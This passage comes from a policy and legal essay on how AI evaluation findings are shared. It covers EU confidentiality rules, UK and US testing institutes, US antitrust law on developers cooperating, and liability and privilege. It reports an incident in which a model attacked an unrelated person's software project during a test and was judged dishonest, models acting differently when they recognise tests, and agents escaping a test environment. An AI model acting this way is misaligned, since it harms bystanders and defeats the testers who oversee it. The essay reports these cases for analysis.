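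- **Foreign regulators.** The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

The exception for warnings matters most in the medicine case. If a market surveillance authority learned that the clinic assistant gave dangerous doses, Article 78 would not stop it from telling clinics which product was affected and what to avoid. The exception only preserves existing powers, so the authority would need a legal basis elsewhere. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance provides one for products within its scope. An authority can order a company to alert users at risk, and if the company doesn't act, the authority must restrict or withdraw the product and inform the public.

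Extra limits apply when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems. An authority that receives confidential information about such a system from another authority must consult both the supplier of the information and the authority using the system before disclosing anything that would endanger security. Flaws in police systems are therefore likely to become public more slowly than those in a clinic's system.

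The exception for foreign regulators may not cover the British and American institutes that test the most advanced models, because they are not regulators. A European official who wanted to send them a confidential finding could still do so with the developer's consent, or could send a warning that left out the confidential details.

### What government testers may publish and share

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both test models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release.

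The public knows little about the exact terms of the agreements between the institutes and AI companies. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with both companies, but these set out broad aims without detailed rules on publishing test results. Outsiders have to infer the limits on disclosure mainly from what the institutes have published.

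The two institutes can exchange results when a developer cooperates. Their governments agreed in April 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, and later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The public reports appeared about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's. Early customers therefore began using both models without the governments' findings, which were available to the developers.

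A published report can also omit the model names that customers most need. In May 2024, the British institute reported that five publicly available models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colour. A clinic could learn from the report that safeguards were generally weak, but not whether its own product used the "Green" model or the "Purple" one. Earlier that year, the institute had said it would publish only selected results and hold back proprietary and sensitive information.

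CAISI was much more direct about models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by name with American ones. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models it tested. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to run the models, so it didn't risk losing access by publishing the results. Politics probably also contributed to the contrast with the colour-coded report, since the US government had asked for an assessment of Chinese AI.

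Private reporting to the developer can work very well. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Private reporting would be less useful for a fault that customers have to guard against themselves, such as a wrong dose in a product the developer doesn't control.

The case for limiting what the UK and US AI safety institutes share with other governments is similar to the case for banking secrecy. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the two institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies, whose members had promised to share test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr warns that companies with no legal obligation to cooperate could withhold information if an institute passed it on too widely, and that leaked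 results could point competitors or attackers towards promising methods. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and definitions of incidents by default, decide case by case on test results after a model's release, and normally withhold pre-release results from the network as a whole, though close allies might still get them.

This is a sensible starting point for research results, but a confirmed danger in a model already in use should not wait for a case-by-case decision. Thurnherr also recognises that keeping companies' trust may matter less if the institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. Until then, a developer can influence a government tester much as it can influence METR, by controlling future access.

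National law also limits what government testers can disclose. American officials can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. British officials owe a duty of confidence, though English courts can excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest. Neither rule should prevent a tester from saying that a public model gives a dangerous answer, since any user could discover this. An official who isn't sure whether they may disclose a finding will probably ask the developer first, which takes time.

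### The UK institute's test in July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no harm resulted.

Four groups needed different information. The maintainer needed to know within hours what to check and remove. Anthropic needed the full record to study the model's behaviour. Other organisations that run such tests needed to know that this one had reached a stranger, since theirs might do the same. The public needed an account of what had happened and how serious it was.

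Anthropic and the public both knew about the incident by October, when the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Other testers could read both. The publication dates do not show when the institute told the maintainer, who was the person at immediate risk. Protecting a developer's secrets could not have justified delaying that warning, because the warning would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic builds its models.

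The reports were frank. The institute named the model and disclosed that, in its replays of the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much safer they would be outside a test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

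Whatever its terms, the agreement between the institute and Anthropic did not keep an embarrassing result about a named model from the public. That is encouraging but may not be typical, because someone outside both organisations witnessed the incident, so it would have been difficult to keep quiet. When a model fails inside a closed test, only the tester and the developer know, and whether anyone else hears about it depends on what they have agreed.

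## Antitrust law and sharing between competing developers

When a model fails in a closed test, its developer may have good reason to think that competing models fail in the same way. Developers often cite antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, as a reason not to tell one another. American antitrust law rarely forbids a developer to tell a rival about a flaw, such as a model responding to a half-finished nursing note with a dangerous dose, but it may well forbid the two companies to agree on a response, such as delaying their next models together. Sharing findings and slowing down together carry very different legal risks, though public debate often treats them as a single issue.

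Antitrust law gives a developer no good reason to keep a fault from its customers. Telling the maker of the clinic product to block answers about doses doesn't reduce competition.

### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers agreements, so a company that acts alone doesn't violate it. Companies can face fines of up to $100 million and individuals can go to prison, though the Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only against obvious cartels. Private parties who suffer a loss can sue for three times the amount, even if the government doesn't object to the conduct.

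Taken literally, section 1 of the Sherman Act would ban almost any business contract, so courts read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A court condemns these without asking whether they did any harm or had a good motive. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Finally, the court weighs the harm against any remaining benefit. This process requires expert witnesses and often takes years, so even a company that expects to win has a reason to stay out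 of court.

When rivals exchange information without agreeing on anything else, courts apply the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that such exchanges can make a market more competitive. They can also help rivals coordinate. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given one another their latest prices on request, in a market that relatively few sellers dominated. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that exchanged salary data, a federal appeals court said the relevant factors include how concentrated the market is and whether the information is current, specific and private.

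Courts worry about competitors sharing information when the competitors are few and the information is current, specific and private, because these conditions help rivals predict one another's prices and plans. The leading AI developers are few, and the most useful safety findings fit that description. But knowing, for example, that a rival's filter misses half-finished nursing notes doesn't help a developer charge more.

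Safety is not a general defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. A developer can therefore argue that sharing information about flaws improves everyone's products, but not that the public would be safer if AI companies competed less.

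### From a jailbreak to a joint delay

The table estimates how American courts would treat four things that competing developers might do.

| Act | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a rival a jailbreak | Almost certainly lawful | Asking the rival to hold back a product in return |
| Exchanging evaluation results | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Revealing what an unreleased model can do or when it will launch |
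| Pooling data on model copying | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Agreeing which customers to cut off |
| Jointly delaying a release | Possibly illegal per se, and hard to defend under the rule of reason | The agreement to delay is itself the problem |

A developer that emails a jailbreak to a rival hasn't agreed to anything. Even a standing arrangement to swap jailbreaks leaves each company free to decide what to build, when to sell it and at what price, and so does sharing the nursing note. The sender should leave out its own launch plans, because the rival doesn't need them to test its model.

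In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own Claude models did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but got more wrong. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the exercise remains an important precedent for direct competitors testing each other's models and publishing unflattering results without an antitrust exemption.

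Felstead suggests that the two companies may have limited themselves to released models because they feared regulators. That is a guess, and ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. Results from unreleased models do carry more antitrust risk, because they show what a competitor is about to sell and how good it is. A developer that learned its rival was six months behind might slow down. The companies could reduce this risk by sending the results only to safety staff or an outside evaluator and leaving out launch dates.

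Pooling data on the copying of models is harder to classify because the motives are mixed. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's office says Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models (*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). A lab that spreads its accounts over several American developers may look unremarkable to each of them. The developers could compare account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are scrambled so that companies can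 match them without reading them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, identified these kinds of data as useful, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them detect fraudulent orders. Developers that exchange evidence of fraudulent accounts can make a similar argument if each decides for itself which accounts to close. If they agreed to cut off the same customers, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott. A legitimate start-up listed by mistake could lose access to every leading model at once. Developers also want to stop copying because copies are cheap competition, so a court would look closely at how they used the data.

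Antitrust law comes closest to prohibiting cooperation when developers agree to delay their work. In a coordinated pause, developers stop work on a type of model when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Felstead considers this perhaps the most practical and useful safety measure available, but a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences under section 1. A court might be more lenient towards a two-week pause to repair one specific flaw, but no developer could count on that. Just Security warns that public safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason, and *Professional Engineers* helps to explain why.

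A developer may still pause alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after its agents escaped from a test environment. But acting alone can be hard to distinguish from agreeing. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. Once the two had settled the terms, they might have an agreement to restrict output.

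### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The clearest evidence of what competitors can already share comes from the Forum's members, who signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data
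- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, with details of who may be responsible and how they attack
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in dangerous ways

All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are party to the agreement, according to Meserole. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

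The published categories specify what information members may send but not how recipients may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, however, describes two uses. Members have used the information to make their own models safer and more secure, and the Forum has used it to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a biologist or security engineer with a legitimate purpose or from an attacker.

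By then the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. It doesn't say how many reports members shared or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Outsiders can't tell whether companies share their most serious findings or how quickly they share them. But six of the largest competitors in AI exchange jailbreaks under existing law, which is evidence against the view that antitrust law forbids it.

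The dangerous dose would fit the agreement's wording because it is a flaw that compromises a model's safety. It fits less well with the Forum's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A member would probably be free to share it but might not think to use this channel.

### What caution has prevented

Meserole testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4, 2026. In the written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information, especially about distillation, companies may share under antitrust and export control law. According to Just Security, Meserole said in spoken remarks that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not talked about countermeasures at all.

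This is the most specific public evidence that antitrust caution has stopped something. It stopped a discussion of joint countermeasures, but the exchange of jailbreaks and other findings went ahead. Meserole also testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation. The smaller lead doesn't show how much harm the caution did, because nobody knows how much copying a joint response would have prevented.

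Legal caution also slows sharing in ways that leave no record. A researcher who notices that a flaw probably affects a competitor's model may have to ask a lawyer before calling anyone, and the lawyer has to analyse the facts of each case, so a busy researcher may not bother. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason why more cooperation doesn't happen, and that start-ups may face a higher barrier because they can afford less legal advice. The employees spoke off the record, so readers can't check how often this occurs. The article's writers also have a stake in the issue, because they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and now supports that bill.

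Competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A developer's willingness to share findings in other ways is a rough test of whether it is held back by these motives or by a genuine fear of antitrust law. If its only worry is a private exchange with rivals, it could publish the finding or, when publication is too dangerous, give it to a government tester. A developer that refuses every option probably has some other reason for not sharing.

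### The withdrawn guidelines

Lawyers used to be able to consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000 by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects and created "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm, such as collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market.

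The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented, according to Felstead.

The withdrawal didn't change the law, because the guidelines had never bound the courts. The guidelines might also have given little comfort to the leading AI developers, whose combined market share is far above 20%. The withdrawal didn't stop the Forum's members from signing their agreement three months later. It probably matters more to a company outside the Forum, whose lawyer now has to rely on court decisions about other industries, such as cement and cardboard boxes.

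The other ways of getting reassurance are slow or poorly suited to informal sharing. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but either can take months. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss. But to get the limit on damages, companies must notify the government of a formal venture, which is impractical for a researcher who wants to warn a counterpart the same day. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

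New guidance would be quicker than a statute. The agencies have asked for public comments on replacing the 2000 guidelines, and several research groups urged them to cover AI security. In 2014 the agencies issued similar guidance on cybersecurity, and Congress followed with an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Guidance can't stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law, which is the main argument for asking Congress to act again.

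### The July 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law: exchanging information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and agreeing to delay or limit an AI system to reduce such a risk. Any organisation outside the federal government could use the exemption, including hospitals and start-ups as well as large developers.

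The bill covers six risks, which are that AI could:

- end up in the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or secret development, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety
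- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down
- improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. It could still meet this test if an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. Recipients could use the information only for security, and would need reasonable internal controls to keep it out of their other work. The sharing provision expressly excludes price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information.

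These conditions could make the bill less useful to cautious lawyers. Because the exemption is a defence that the company must prove, it may not end a lawsuit early, and the cost of a lawsuit is much of what deters companies now. The exclusive purpose test could also be hard to meet when companies share information about distillation, the threat that the sponsors emphasise most. Developers want to stop copying partly to protect their sales, and a plaintiff would argue that protecting sales is a substantial purpose.

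Developers planning a joint delay would have to send the Justice Department written notice beforehand, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires notice only for delays and other limits, not for sharing, although Senator Adam Schiff's office says it is required before "any coordinated action". The companies wouldn't need approval or have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would stay secret, and the department could use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction.

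The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop companies that acted in good faith if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, a joint delay might increase those risks if it gave a less careful developer time to take the lead.

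The dangerous dose almost certainly falls outside the six risks listed in the bill. Existing law already allows a developer to warn its rivals about it, but the bill doesn't state that sharing outside its list remains lawful. A cautious lawyer might therefore treat the list as the limit of what is safe to share. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence confirming that existing law still applies to other sharing.

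The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's page for the bill (2026) still listed no later action in August. Supporters have also tried to attach the idea to larger bills. Latta proposed a similar exemption, including one for joint delays, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. Like the whistleblower bill, the Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

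A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That could help developers recognise copying, with or without the antitrust exemption.

### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

The debate intensified on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together. Amodei wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI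 had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an injunction.

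According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), *Buist v. Anthropic* rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

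The alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, so a victory for the subscribers wouldn't make it unlawful to send a rival a jailbreak. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), their complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and executives who praise one another's ideas in public may not have agreed to anything. Lehane's remark could help the subscribers more, depending on what the companies were working on. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to prove that a slowdown caused them a loss.

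The suit could still discourage companies from sharing findings. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If that argument succeeds, lawyers will advise companies not to ask in public whether a safety plan is legal. They may also tell researchers to avoid contact with competitors while the case is open, since any message about safety could be shown to a jury.

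### Who would benefit from an exemption?

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Ferguson gave a first hint of the Trump administration's view. Speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations can keep newcomers out, and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with one another. The administration has since dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to shield themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the request a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

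Ferguson's suspicion is consistent with the earlier dissent over the guidelines, because guidelines explain how existing law applies to companies that cooperate, while an exemption takes some of their conduct outside that law.

Past cases partly support the critics. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers which of their technical discussions were acceptable, including talks on quality standards for the fluid used to clean the exhaust. AI developers could likewise use safety talks to agree on a low level of safety.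 An American exemption wouldn't protect them in the EU, whose treaty prohibits agreements that limit technical development.

The bill has support beyond incumbent developers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the conservative America First Policy Institute, safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and Health-ISAC, a network through which health organisations share information about security threats. Google is the only leading AI developer on the list. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument even for people who think the legal risk is small, because removing that risk would make commercial reasons for silence easier to see.

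For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One wanted prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. A respondent who opposed any exemption conceded that companies may avoid beneficial cooperation for fear of legal risk. Because the question was about slowing down, the answers are strong evidence against exempting joint delays but much weaker evidence on whether to exempt the exchange of findings.

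Just Security's best examples in favour of joint delays involve companies that don't want to be the first to slow down. An executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each could fear falling behind if it did so alone. An antitrust exemption is one way to solve this problem. The government could also require the same review period from every developer, so that none would need an agreement with its rivals.

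Just Security also considers abuse of the bill highly unlikely because of its safeguards. This is convincing for sharing, since the companies bear the burden of proof and exchanging jailbreaks gives them little opportunity to raise prices or exclude anyone. The worst likely outcome is that participating companies fix flaws that smaller developers never hear about, and the Forum already creates some of that risk without an exemption.

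The safeguards for joint delays are weaker. Subscribers and smaller rivals could challenge a bad agreement only if they found out about it, and the notice to the Justice Department would be secret. The leading companies would also benefit from a delay that preserved their lead. Congress could pass the sharing provision by itself and address joint delays in a separate law requiring government approval, a public notice and a fixed end date.

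Antitrust agencies could tell developers that sharing jailbreaks, flaws and test results is ordinarily lawful if they leave out prices, costs and launch dates. Such a statement wouldn't bind a court, but it would let a company's lawyers approve this sharing in advance, so its researchers could call a competitor the day they find a flaw.

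## Liability, and safety findings as evidence in court

Even if a developer's antitrust lawyers let its researchers contact a competitor, its litigation lawyers may object, for fear that someone will one day read a jury the researchers' email about a dangerous dose. The risk of liability may deter the researchers from sending the email, but it doesn't make sending it illegal. How much it should deter them depends on who would receive the email. American law often holds a company liable for failing to warn its customers about a known danger, but rarely for failing to tell its rivals.

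### The case for writing nothing down

The argument for silence starts from the fact that once an evaluator sends the developer a report on the half-finished nursing note, the developer can't credibly say it was unaware of the fault. Courts restrict the use of out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert, so the report alone might not prove that the model was defective, but it can still prove that someone told the developer about the fault.

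A company's knowledge of a danger makes several legal claims against it easier to win. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and doing nothing about a known danger is much harder to defend. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the company should have told users about a risk it knew of or could have discovered. If the company consciously disregarded people's safety, a court may also award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company.

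The injured person can then demand the documents in discovery, the stage before trial in an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant emails, test results and chat messages. An NDA doesn't prevent this, because a court can order both the evaluator and the developer to produce the report. Such documents can be damaging. Lawyers suing social media companies in Los Angeles presented internal TikTok documents describing a "slot machine effect" and Meta documents linking beauty filters to body dissatisfaction, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. One of the lawyers said the companies' records described "the exact type of harm" that the plaintiff claimed.

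Lawyers therefore advise employees to be careful about what they write. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, told a court that such advice is routine in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), citing an article for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of the advice improves documents. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" is guessing at a legal conclusion, and a lawyer is right to suggest describing the test result instead. But after such training, an engineer may decide not to mention the result at all.

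### When silence is the greater risk

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a company is safer if it stays quiet. In many American states, a seller's duty to warn continues after the sale. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a widely cited version of this rule in 1998. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would do so, which is the case when:

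- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk
- a warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning

The dangerous dose example easily meets these conditions if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer has its customers' email addresses, a warning would take an hour to write, and a child could die without one. The developer also supplies the model every day, so a court might not need a special rule about old sales to find a duty to warn. The duty is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who has it. Some states also limit or reject the duty.

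Avoiding knowledge of a risk is not a reliable defence. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were knowable from the best science available at the time, even if it never looked for them. But proving what a company should have known is harder than proving what it did know, so the law still leaves some incentive not to test.

A finding can still come out in court even if the developer never writes it down. Lawyers can question the developer's engineers under oath, and the evaluator will have its own copy of the results. A company usually looks worst to a jury when it knew about a danger and did nothing. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable and managers had sold the car anyway. If Ford had fixed the tank after those tests,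 the same records would have helped its defence.

Lawyers are right to discourage careless speculation, but they make a mistake if they discourage a developer from warning its customers about a confirmed danger. But a developer usually has no duty to warn a competitor's users, so telling the competitor fulfills no legal obligation and creates a document that could be used in court. The same applies to telling researchers about a near miss that the developer has already fixed. Fear of liability probably suppresses these voluntary disclosures most, and they are also the ones that would help other companies find the same flaw.

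### What privilege protects

Two rules let companies keep some documents out of a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts. For example, if a developer learns that its AI model recommended a wrong dose and asks its lawyer whether it must warn clinics, privilege covers the question but not the fact that the model recommended the wrong dose.

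A company usually loses attorney-client privilege over a document by giving it to an outsider. Work-product protection is harder to lose, and normally ends only if sharing the document puts it in an opponent's hands or makes that likely. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company can't give privileged material to a government agency and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Companies with a common legal interest, such as defendants in the same lawsuit, can often exchange privileged material without losing the privilege, but a general wish to build safer models may not count as a common legal interest.

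A developer's lawyer therefore has a good reason not to forward a legal analysis of the dosing fault to the maker of the clinic product, but that reason does not apply to disclosing the fault itself. In litigation over Meta's effects on young users, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) rejected an argument that Meta had waived privilege by speaking publicly about its research. Discussing the same topic as the legal advice was not a waiver, because Meta had not revealed any specific advice. By the same reasoning, the developer can send customers a separate notice of the fault and keep its lawyer's advice private.

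Federal law gives certain patient safety records their own privilege and gives companies immunity for sharing information about some cyber threats, but most AI findings have only general protections.

### The Capital One report

Companies sometimes route an investigation through a law firm in the hope that its report will be protected from disclosure as work product. This may not work. In 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected Capital One's claim that a report on its data breach was work product (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

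Capital One, an American bank, hired the security company Mandiant in 2015 to help it respond to any future incident. After the bank confirmed a data breach in July 2019, its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The services and payment terms stayed the same, but Mandiant would now work under the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them. The report later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Customers suing over the breach also asked for the report.

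The court applied a two-part test. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which it plainly was. Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation. The bank failed to show this because it had already contracted to receive the same information for business reasons, and had at first paid for it from a fund for "business critical" expenses. The court ordered the bank to give the customers the report, but restricted how it could be used.

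Capital One lost mainly because it would have needed the report anyway. The court treated the report's wide distribution only as further evidence of a business purpose, and did not decide whether sharing it had waived any protection.

The same reasoning would apply to most AI evaluations. A developer that tests every model before release can't protect the results as work product by copying in a lawyer. Documents that a company prepares to satisfy a regulator don't qualify either, as the law firm Traub Lieberman notes in its summary of the rule. Withholding a routine evaluation from customers therefore does little to stop a future plaintiff from obtaining it.

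Capital One objected that the decision would push companies to drop experienced security firms or hire unfamiliar ones after an incident. The court answered that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. A developer could do this by having its engineers investigate the fault and share their findings while a separate team prepares for a lawsuit. A large company can manage this, but a small maker of clinic software may not be able to afford two investigations.

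### Meta's lawyers and the research on teenagers

Lawyers can also influence what a company's researchers write. The D.C. Superior Court's order concerned four sets of messages among Meta researchers, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced coordinated lawsuits over harm to young users. In two sets, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. In the other two, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign a study, and changes to a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

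Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not withhold the messages. The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from legal advice that a client uses to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District of Columbia, other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

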